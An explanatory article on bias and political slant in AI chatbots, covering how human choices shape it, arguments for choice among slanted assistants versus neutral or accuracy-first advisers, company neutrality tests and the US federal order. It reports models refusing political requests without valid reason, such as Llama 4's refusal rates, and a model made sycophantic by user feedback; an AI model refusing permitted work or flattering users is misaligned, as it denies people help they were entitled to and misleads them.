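# Bias in AI Systems: What Models Inherit from People, Whether Neutrality Is Possible, and Choosing an AI by Its Slant

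## What bias in an AI system means, and where human judgement enters

Bias in an AI system is a systematic lean in its outputs, either towards a viewpoint or against a group of people. The best-known systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each is built on a language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. People also write sample answers for the model to imitate, judge its drafts, and write the instructions that accompany its conversations. Human opinions and prejudices can enter the system at any of these points, and people can also try to remove them there.

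Bias also occurs in older and simpler AI systems. A program that ranks job applicants or loan requests can treat one group worse than another without producing any text. The loudest dispute about chatbots is over slant, meaning bias towards one political side in what a system says, stresses or leaves out. This dispute is harder to settle because two people can agree that an answer favours one side and still disagree about whether it should.

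### What people mean by "bias"

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard. The definition is useful because anyone who complains of bias must then name the standard, and a system can easily meet one standard while violating another.

Statisticians judge bias against the truth about some population. Random errors fall on both sides of that truth and roughly cancel out, whereas a biased estimate keeps missing in the same direction. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that learns only from the streets of Pittsburgh, picks up local driving customs, and then misjudges drivers in the rest of the United States. This counts as bias only because the car's makers meant to sell it nationwide, and nothing would be wrong with the car if it were meant only for Pittsburgh.

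A different standard is fair treatment of groups. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who uses human assessors' ratings of job candidates to build software that predicts which candidates are suitable. The software picks women far less often than men. The engineer collects many more records of women, but the result doesn't change because the new ratings reflect the same prejudice. Each rating is a label, the answer that a person or record attaches to a training example and that the system learns to reproduce. The engineer wanted to predict ability, but the labels recorded only the assessors' opinions of it.

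US courts recognise two forms of unlawful bias against groups. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. Regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring either, according to *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US government's standards institute.

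The third sense of bias is political slant, a failure to treat political sides even-handedly. A reply can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. In a clear example from the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the newspaper asked several models about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. OpenAI's model answered that the ruling should be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's models set out opposing views.

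A system can therefore reproduce its data perfectly and still be biased in the second or third sense. Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for one version of this. In 2018, 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. An image search for "CEO" that returned women 5 percent of the time would have represented those companies accurately, but it would also have reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women. Whether it should have done so is a question about values that can't be settled with better data.

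The same goes for politics. Suppose 70 percent of the writing on an issue argues for one side. A model that argues for that side 70 percent of the time has copied its source accurately, but its answers still lean toward that side. The 70 percent may not match public opinion, because the people who publish a lot of text are not a random sample of the public. It may not match the evidence either.

Correcting one kind of bias can mean adding another, so an instruction to remove bias is incomplete unless it specifies which bias. Danks and London describe a program that helps allocate health care. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that shows a fairer distribution of care than the real one, so that it does not perpetuate the existing pattern. The program would then be statistically biased because its developers wanted to avoid a moral bias.

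### From raw text to an answer

In the Washington Post's test, the models behind ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek argued against the death penalty. Schaul notes that Gallup has consistently found that most Americans support it. An outsider cannot tell which step in making those models produced that answer, but the steps are well known, and at each one somebody makes a choice that could tilt the result.

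**Collecting and filtering text.** A developer starts by gathering text, much of it from the internet, and discards a good deal of it, including duplicates, spam, and pages that look badly written or offensive. People choose the sources and decide what counts as bad writing. On the death penalty, the raw collection might include court opinions, newspaper columns, campaign groups' reports, sermons and angry comment threads. A filter that favours polished prose will keep a law review article but may drop a comment thread, and the two could easily differ in their politics. The choice of languages also matters, because people in countries that abolished capital punishment long ago write about it differently from people in countries that still use it.

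In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of an unfinished sentence in which a woman, instead of turning left, turns in a direction the model must fill in. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used. Over billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. OpenAI acknowledged that it also learns some of the biases in the text.

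If 60 of every 100 similar passages in the training data go on to argue for abolition, a well-trained model will continue such a passage that way about 60 percent of the time. The model has no settled opinion at this point, and if it is given the opening of a prosecutor's speech, it will continue as a prosecutor. Developers influence the odds by deciding how much weight each source gets. For example, they may train the model on an encyclopedia several times and on a forum only once.

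In post-training, the later stages of training, the developer turns a model that can imitate all kinds of text into an assistant. One method is to train it to respond like example answers written by people or by other models. On a contested subject such as the death penalty, the model will tend to do what most of the examples on such subjects do, whether that is laying out two sides or giving a verdict.

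Another method is preference feedback. A rater compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A second program learns from many such comparisons to score answers, so that the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before this training.

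An idealized calculation shows how much that penalty can matter. Suppose the model initially writes answers for and against abolition equally often, and raters prefer the answer in favour 55 times out of 100. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of the preferred kind of answer by e^(g/β), where g is the gap in scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Here g is the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. With β at 1, the model ends up favouring abolition 55 percent of the time, just as the raters did. With β at 0.1, it favours abolition 88 percent of the time. The lower setting turns a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the product, and an engineer may have chosen it without thinking about politics.

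So it matters who the raters are and what the company tells them to reward. In 2023 OpenAI said that its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and that any bias that emerged anyway was a bug. Ordinary users can act as raters too. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of whether models follow their developers' rules, mentions OpenAI's disclosure that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users had made one model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Someone who supports executions and someone who opposes them may each click thumbs-up when the model agrees with them, and a model trained on both people's clicks may learn to agree with whoever is asking.

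Companies also write general rules for conduct and train models to follow them. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a passage describing the aim of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Few people would object to that aim, but whoever applies it must still make difficult judgements, such as which views on capital punishment are significant and which sources are reliable.

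**The system prompt.** After training, the developer can still steer the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's conversation. Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a section on even-handedness. Under this section, Claude may decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue and should be cautious about offering its own opinion. If a user asks for the case for abolishing the death penalty, Claude is to present supporters' best case and finish with opposing arguments or disputes about the evidence. It is also to state settled facts plainly and add no verdict of its own on what is "genuinely contested". Much depends on which questions count as settled. Whether executions deter murder, for instance, could be treated as settled or contested, depending on how someone reads the research.

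A company could use the same tool to push a view. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. This commitment does not cover unintended bias.

**Web search.** Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The software turns the user's question into a search query, retrieves some pages and passes text from them to the model, which uses it to write the reply. The answer then depends partly on how the search results are ranked and on which publishers the company blocks or pays. It may dwell on wrongful convictions if the top result is an abolitionist group's fact sheet about them, or on victims if the top result is a page by a prosecutors' association. Even if the model summarised each page faithfully, the two users would come away with different impressions.

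**Memory of the user.** Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations, and users can often add preferences. Personalization means adapting answers to what the system knows or infers about a person. A user who once mentioned a murdered relative might get a gentler answer about the death penalty than a law student would, which seems considerate. A user whose past chats reveal strong conservative or progressive views might get an answer that fits those views, which is more troubling. The company decides what the system remembers and whether memory is on by default, and the user supplies the personal details and preferences. Hsu reported in the New York Times (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*) that researchers studying such differences in election answers said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

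### The app and the developer interface

Most people use AI models through a consumer app or website. Researchers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions and collect the replies automatically. Even when the model has the same name in both places, the app adds the company's system prompt and possibly search, memory and other layers that outsiders cannot see. With the API, the person running the test supplies most of the instructions.

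Researchers cannot simply copy the app's settings to the developer interface. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompts in its Claude apps do not apply to the developer interface, and the company does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven systems through both the app and the developer interface and got different scores. On a test of social stereotypes, the ranking of two OpenAI models reversed between the two. Adding publicly circulating system prompts barely narrowed the accuracy gap. Part of the difference may come from companies running slightly different versions of a model in the app and the developer interface, which Wang and colleagues could not check.

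Web search widens the gap between answers from a model's app and answers from its developer interface, though some of the variation would be there anyway. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put health questions to an OpenAI model with search switched on. When they repeated a question through the same route, two answers shared only about 17 or 18 percent of the web pages they cited. When one answer came from the app and the other from the developer interface, the overlap was about 11 percent.

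The Washington Post tested models for political slant through the developer interface and told them to write no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side of an argument. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, where Claude generally has more space for context. These are fair points about what the test measured, but they come from companies that control the missing information. An outsider who wants to know what the app tells a voter in Ohio about the death penalty has to ask the app many times, from more than one account, and the company may change the system prompt the following week.

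### Three responses

People who accept that human judgement enters at every stage still disagree about what to do. Some would let users choose among AI systems with different slants, as readers choose newspapers. Others want one adviser that all sides can trust. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes a similar aim, a ChatGPT that is objective by default. A third group wants developers to aim for accuracy and accept whatever slant results.

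The choice between them depends partly on values and partly on questions that researchers can investigate. These include whether slant comes mainly from the training text or from what companies do afterwards, whether anyone can measure it well enough to compare products, and whether anyone can define neutrality, in the sense of favouring no side of a dispute, and build a system that achieves it. It also matters whether people pick an AI for its politics and, if they do, how much that AI then changes what they think.

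## The case for letting people choose among biased systems

Some prominent figures in AI think people should choose a chatbot the way they choose a newspaper. They mainly worry that a few companies could end up controlling all the choices.

### LeCun's argument from the press

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has argued for years that people should be able to choose among biased systems. He made this case in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Google's Gemini chatbot had just drawn a Black George Washington and Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, and critics blamed an attempt to correct for bias. LeCun said that biases in training data offend some people and the corrections then offend others.

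LeCun also argued that an unbiased system is impossible, and that better engineering wouldn't help, because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". He granted that some facts are beyond dispute, but a useful assistant also has to deal with morals, religion and politics, where people disagree about what a fair answer would be. Whichever way its makers push it, some people will call it biased, so no single system can seem unbiased to everyone. Big companies try anyway because they can't risk offending many customers, and LeCun thought this explained Gemini better than the politics of Google's engineers did.

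This matters much more if people come to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, as LeCun expects. Systems that answer directly would replace search engines, and smart glasses would translate a menu or explain a monument while the wearer looked at it. If a handful of companies on the US west coast supplied all of this, they would control what he called the repository of all human knowledge. He said the French government would never accept this, and that such control would endanger democracy even if the companies meant well.

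He proposes the remedy democracies found for the press, which is to have many free sources that disagree with one another. He says science works the same way, with researchers arguing for different views until a consensus forms.

Building a large model from scratch costs so much that only a few companies can do it, so variety won't appear by itself. LeCun proposes open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter. A government, a charity or a group of citizens could then fine-tune one, meaning train it further on a smaller collection of their own material. He mentioned a project to make Meta's Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages, and a start-up that hoped to bring medical information to people in Senegal in their own languages.

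Few people would object to either project. A model fine-tuned to argue one party's line is a harder case. Fridman raised the concern that people might become even more divided if left-wing and right-wing voters each had their own model. LeCun replied that there must be limits, as there are to free speech. He proposed that every model have a minimum set of safeguards that everybody could agree on, and that each community add its own rules. Such safeguards might keep a model from producing dangerous or toxic material, but they wouldn't do much about the division Fridman described.

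Meta stood to gain from open models, since by LeCun's account it could make money from what other people built on Llama. But LeCun left the company at the end of 2025 and still makes the same argument. In June 2026 he told a United Nations audience that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system" and that the world needs a wide variety of assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press", according to Belshaw's (2026) transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at a Paris trade fair that month he compared the bias in every model to the bias in every newspaper and warned that "democracy is in big trouble" without a variety of assistants.

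By then Meta had grown more secretive and Chinese companies led in open models, so LeCun was promoting an alternative called Project Tapestry. Members in several countries train a shared model. Each can keep its data to itself and send the others only the numbers that make up the model, and any member can then build its own version.

### One system with adjustable views

OpenAI started from a similar premise, but its remedy keeps everyone on the same product. In the 2023 post that described its instructions to raters, it also promised to let users define ChatGPT's values within limits set by society. Users would be able to get answers that other people, including OpenAI's own staff, strongly disagreed with. The company's reason was close to LeCun's. Building one uniform system and making all the rules itself would break its charter's commitment to avoid concentrating power. It also warned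 that taking customization too far could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

A month later, in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman said that "no two people are ever going to agree" that a given model is free of bias on every subject, and that the answer was to give users finer control. He thought societies would agree only on very broad limits, within which countries might train their models differently. Earlier that year, TechYes reported, Altman had imagined users writing a few pages about their values, which the system would read and follow "because it should be your AI".

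OpenAI's later statements are not quite consistent. Its *The power of personalized AI* (2025) told users that one person's customised ChatGPT might respond very differently from another's, and that this was "very much by design". Six months later, OpenAI described the settings mainly as a way to adjust tone and style, and said that they "don't change the facts". The next month, Altman told reporters that ChatGPT should start from a middle position and that users should be able to push it a long way from there. According to Newsio's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025), he said that users who wanted it to be "super woke" should get that, and so should users who wanted it to be conservative.

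The company's rulebook partly reconciles these statements. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates guidelines, which the model may drop based on hints such as the user's history, from defaults that only an explicit request can override. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Objectivity has stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can steer the model's point of view, but its truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". So users can get a partisan answer by asking for one, but merely sounding partisan shouldn't change the answer they get.

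How much this freedom is worth depends on how many people use it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that one set of behaviours will probably never suit everyone, but also that "the defaults of a model are powerful". To get public input on those defaults, the company had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to questions on which values differ. Their rankings matched those of a model applying OpenAI's rules about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered in areas that included political content. OpenAI suggested that future work might produce several defaults for different value systems. Somebody would still have to decide which default to give people who never change their settings.

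### Lowering the stakes

Harrison reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, thought it a good idea, on the face of it, for companies to build models with different political views. Hall said this "lowers the stakes and no company is seen as dictating values to everyone", and that people feel less coerced. Someone who dislikes one model's answers on abortion can use another, and so has less reason to fight over what the first one says.

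This argument would hold even if someone managed to build a neutral system, because people might still resent having no alternative to it. But Hall himself wondered whether it is good or bad if an AI that people choose for its values "only tells you things you already believe".

### Three kinds of choice

LeCun wants people to be able to choose among assistants from different companies. With that choice, no single company sets the limits for every assistant. Everyone who picks a particular assistant gets roughly the same product, so critics can examine it and rivals can criticize it.

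OpenAI's proposal lets people set the views of one system. A user can switch sides by typing a sentence, which is easier than buying a second newspaper to read the opposing case. But OpenAI still sets the default and the outer limits, and its training largely determines how ChatGPT imitates each viewpoint, such as a conservative one, when a user asks for it.

In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall describes a small web app he built that answers a political question neutrally and then offers a menu of openly ideological answers. He notes that a company's attempt to represent a viewpoint can easily become a caricature, and suggests that political groups could help write the personas behind those answers.

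A system can also adapt to its user without asking. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued for this in *Aggregator’s AI Risk*, soon after the Gemini episode. He called AI "the anti-printing press" because a chatbot gives one answer, while a search engine can offer something for everyone. No single answer can please everybody, and a company that needs to serve the whole world will lose the customers it annoys. Google already infers people's interests to sell advertising, and Thompson suggested that it could publish a collection of system prompts and automatically select the best one for each user. He accepted that some people would hold wrong beliefs and that a personalised AI might be even better than today's algorithms at encouraging those beliefs, but he attributed this to the human condition.

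Calling Thompson's proposal choice is a stretch, because the company guesses what the user wants, and the user may never learn that a neighbour got a different answer to the same question. Hall objects to this. He wants a slant to be "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can't see". He points to US federal guidance that bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". But he also reads the guidance as encouraging models to infer what users want, which would again let models adapt their answers without users knowing.

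The comparison with the press fits LeCun's proposal best and Thompson's worst. A printed newspaper doesn't rewrite its front page for each subscriber.

### Does the conclusion follow?

LeCun's claim that no system will ever seem unbiased to everyone, even if true, doesn't show that people should choose one by its slant. No football referee looks impartial to both sets of fans, but leagues look for referees both teams can tolerate rather than letting each team bring its own.

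The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes something similar for chatbots. Researchers would ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer represents their view fairly, then pick the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. That answer might be far from perfectly neutral and still be much fairer than a partisan one. LeCun's premise supports choosing an AI by its slant only if even the best compromise would be bad, or if searching for it does more harm than good.

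LeCun's own conclusion is narrower, because he asks for a varied supply of assistants, which doesn't tell anybody which one to use. In TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he says that a plurality of newspapers contributes to a balanced picture of reality. But a country can have many newspapers while each citizen reads only one, and then hardly anyone gets a balanced picture.

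The strongest part of Hall's case is that even a chatbot everyone considered fair would be a risk if most people relied on it, because its owner could change it the next day. Elon Musk promised to make his company's chatbot, Grok, politically neutral, but Hall recalls in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that hasty changes led it to call itself "MechaHitler". People who can switch to another assistant have some protection against such changes, whether or not they chose theirs for its politics.

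Hall and two colleagues showed chatbots' answers on contentious issues to a representative sample of Americans. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. This overlap between the parties counts against the strong form of the premise, that bias depends entirely on who is judging, but not against the weaker claim that no system will satisfy everyone.

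LeCun's forecast that people will get most of what they read through assistants would be wrong if they also kept using other sources. Hall cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics, which is a lot for a young product but is little evidence that they have stopped reading other sources.

Choice also helps only if the systems differ. In Hall's 2025 results, Americans rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, which suggests little variety. But a press article from July 2026, excerpted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), found "big rifts" between models on political questions, with Grok mostly agreeing that the very rich deserve their success. If competing companies' models keep diverging like this, variety may depend less on open models than LeCun thinks.

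Open models may also deliver less variety than LeCun hopes. Anyone who fine-tunes a model starts with the leanings it already has, and he expects a few open platforms to dominate, much as Linux does in computing, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. In an early trial reported on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) page, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but didn't significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The project is now working on that gap. If it can't close it, a community could end up with an assistant that answers surveys as its members would but otherwise behaves much like everybody else's.

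Hall's argument would be much weaker if people who picked a partisan assistant became more hostile to the other side, since that would raise the stakes again. It would also matter much less if few people wanted one. In Hall's study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant, though Hall suspects that people who say they prefer such answers may still be drawn to a chatbot that agrees with them.

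## The case for a neutral adviser, and the case for accuracy first

Some people who worry about slanted chatbots don't want a wider choice of them. Those who want one neutral adviser and those who put accuracy first would both call it a mistake to pick an AI for its politics, but they disagree about what a good answer looks like when one side is wrong.

### Why a shared adviser should favour no side

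People who distrust each other can still settle some arguments if they accept the same source. Economists might call such a source a public good, because it benefits everyone in the argument, including people who never paid for it. A company that earns its money by pleasing one camp has little reason to supply one.

Jonathan Stray, who wrote the Center for Human-Compatible AI's proposal on neutrality, expects machines to become the main way people learn about politics. He doesn't object to companies selling partisan assistants, but he thinks these assistants would steer citizens into "congenial filter bubbles" and still leave designers unable to work out the right moral stance on every issue in every country. His example is Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both Armenia and Azerbaijan have claimed. When researchers asked language models which country it belongs to, the answer depended on whether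 the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. An American who picks a conservative chatbot hasn't chosen a side on that question, so the chatbot still needs a sensible default.

Stray points out that a developer could train a model until talking to it had no effect on how people intended to vote, but the model might then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds. His own standard is an answer that each side would call fair to its view. He bases this standard on equal respect for the people who hold the views, and it doesn't require all views to be equally good.

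Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, sees dangers whether AI systems lean the same way or differently. If they all lean left, as he found most did to some degree, the public's views may become more uniform, or the public may split into people who trust AI and people who regard it as a tool of manipulation. If the systems lean in different directions, users may retreat to the ones that agree with them. Rozado expects this to become easier as open models improve and fine-tuning gets cheaper, the development LeCun hopes for. He also worries that a model's lean could affect what AI agents do on a user's behalf, as well as what they say.

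Rozado's report doesn't test these forecasts. He recommends that AI systems stick to facts and avoid taking sides on "lawful normative issues" that divide people along party lines. The word "lawful" makes neutral treatment of an opinion depend on a country's laws, which may seem reasonable in a democracy but much less so in a dictatorship.

### How companies define and test neutrality

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all adopted some version of this aim. In OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company paired its aim of objectivity by default with a rule against "steering users with an agenda". Eight months later, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) broke political bias down into five faults:

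- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- taking up the user's political stance and amplifying it
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when there are several legitimate views and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

A model could have some of these faults without leaning left or right overall. If it flatters angry liberals and angry conservatives equally, its slant may average out to zero, but neither group gets an objective answer.

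To test for the five faults, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One version of the question on border security is a calm question about the border's role, while another begins with the claim that the country is being invaded. A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions made answers less objective than angry conservative ones did. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

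OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand dealt with politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones. The test also left out web search, so it couldn't detect any slant in the choice of sources.

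Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed. In the document that sets out Claude's values, Anthropic compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public and generally keep their politics to themselves. Businesses that build products on Claude can change this default. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company trains Claude partly by rewarding answers that fit written descriptions of its character. Under one of these descriptions, nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers.

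Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for help from opposing political positions, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of health care. A model scored badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, and the two Anthropic models scored 95 and 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably affect the score. The test mostly covered US politics and used only single questions, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations.

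Meta had given a much more favorable account of Llama 4 when it released the model in April 2025. It said all leading models had historically leaned left on contested topics, blamed the text available online, and promised a model that could explain both sides. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on such topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier version. It also said Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as the earlier version. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), experts said Meta seemed to be catering to the political right more than pursuing neutrality.

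Seven months later, Anthropic found that Llama 4 refused 9 percent of Anthropic's requests, the highest rate of any model tested, and scored 30 points below Grok on even-handedness. Both companies may have reported their results honestly, since they asked different questions and Anthropic asked for essays and jokes as well as opinions. But someone who read only Meta's announcement would have a very different idea of how Llama 4 handled politics.

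### Should companies grade themselves?

Hall, who likes the idea of a choice of models, calls these tests serious work but objects in Free Systems that OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as judges. A model that absorbed a bias in training may fail to detect it, much as partisans rarely think they are biased. Hall's surveys also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He doubts the public would trust even accurate ratings, for the same reason that schools don't let students grade their own exams. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.

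Anthropic anticipated part of this objection and had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The agreement between the models shows that the result doesn't depend heavily on one company's model, but both could still be wrong, since two graders with the same blind spot would also agree.

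Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that GPT-5 and Claude, acting as graders, disagreed most over Llama 4. When Llama 4 avoided a request by saying that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, GPT-5 sometimes accepted this as even-handed, while Claude marked the response down for not doing what the user asked. Both judgements are defensible, but they rest on different ideas of fairness, so the choice of grader determines which definition is used.

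Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* objects that outsiders can't tell how the companies developed their tests or whether anyone audited them. This criticism fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions for anyone to reuse. Still, publishing a test doesn't make it independent. Rozado wants outside organisations to monitor AI systems continuously, and Hall wants companies to add ratings from users and third parties to their reports.

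### The US government's definition

Companies were also under political pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality just as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against what it calls "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles.

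The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also contains the rule Hall cited against intentionally building in partisan judgements that the user didn't ask for and can't readily see.

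Because of the word "intentionally", a model that leans left only because of its training text doesn't clearly break that last rule. The order also lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results. In practice, much of the neutrality principle works as a disclosure rule. The penalty could still be expensive, because a vendor that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem must pay for removing its system.

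That December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies detailed instructions. At a minimum, they must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, they may also ask for system prompts and bias test results. They may also ask what changes a company made to satisfy foreign regulators. The guidance told agencies to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. It exempts national security systems, and it requires changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

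Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force until December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it. In late March, Hickok (2026) wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration had not yet imposed any of the penalties it had threatened. Her organisation and others had complained that Grok repeated conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. The government kept expanding its use of Grok anyway, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people.

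Hickok also faults the guidance for relying on vendors' own tests and calls the wording on existing contracts a "massive loophole". The loophole should shrink over time because new contracts must include the new terms and agencies are supposed to add those terms to old contracts before extending them. But xAI, the company behind Grok, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 that would run until about March 2027, when the guidance would have only nine months left.

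A more basic objection is that a government that defines neutrality can introduce its own slant. The Brookings researchers accuse the White House of presenting conservative values as neutrality. The order lists the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, although researchers study both and disagree about how much they explain. If an agency's chatbot gives evidence that employers discriminate by race, its answer might satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still strike an official as dogma. A cautious vendor could avoid that risk by limiting its model's answers on the subject. A future president could also replace the order's list of concepts with one that suits the other party.

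Governments may already influence what models will say. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that models refused 34 percent of requests for politically critical material, such as flyers and poems, about places that restrict speech, compared with 14 percent for more permissive places. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, thinks the difference may reflect governments' efforts to stifle criticism. The difference alone can't show how those efforts would have reached the models.

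The White House replies that it is only choosing what to buy. The order says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". Every buyer has to specify what it wants, and an office that answers questions about pensions has good reason to avoid a chatbot that promotes political causes. The Office of Management and Budget also left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle, which makes the rule read less like an attack on one side.

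This is a good reply if companies make a separate version for the government. It is much weaker if they adjust a single model to keep a federal contract, because then everyone gets the government's preferred version. In their 2025 tests, the Brookings researchers found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved to the right, but they ran those tests before the guidance came out, so the results don't show its effects.

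### When balance misleads

The order treats truth and neutrality as compatible, and they often are, but an accurate chatbot can still look biased. Suppose two parties each make ten checkable claims, and eight of the first party's are true but only five of the second's. An accurate chatbot will contradict the first party twice and the second five times. Anyone who measures slant by counting contradictions will call it biased, and the only way to even up the count is to make the chatbot less accurate.

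The main reason for putting accuracy first is that evidence doesn't fall evenly between parties. An adviser that presents two positions as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one commits what journalists call false balance. Neutrality can also protect the status quo, as Hall notes in Free Systems, because it may suppress new ideas that challenge what most people believe.

Hall's example of excessive neutrality comes from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that particular answer. There was no real dispute to be neutral about. Gemini had probably learned to be cautious with political names and applied that caution where it made no sense.

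Another case could have done more harm. AI Magazine (2025) reports a complaint from GLAAD, an LGBTQ rights organisation, that Llama 4 brought up conversion therapy in answer to some questions. Conversion therapy is the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and GLAAD says all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organisations have condemned it. A GLAAD spokesperson called the answers "both-sidesism" that gives junk science the same standing as established research. GLAAD is an advocacy group, and we can't tell from its complaint how often Llama 4 gave such answers. Still, false balance is a clear risk when a developer wants its model to explain both sides of contentious issues.

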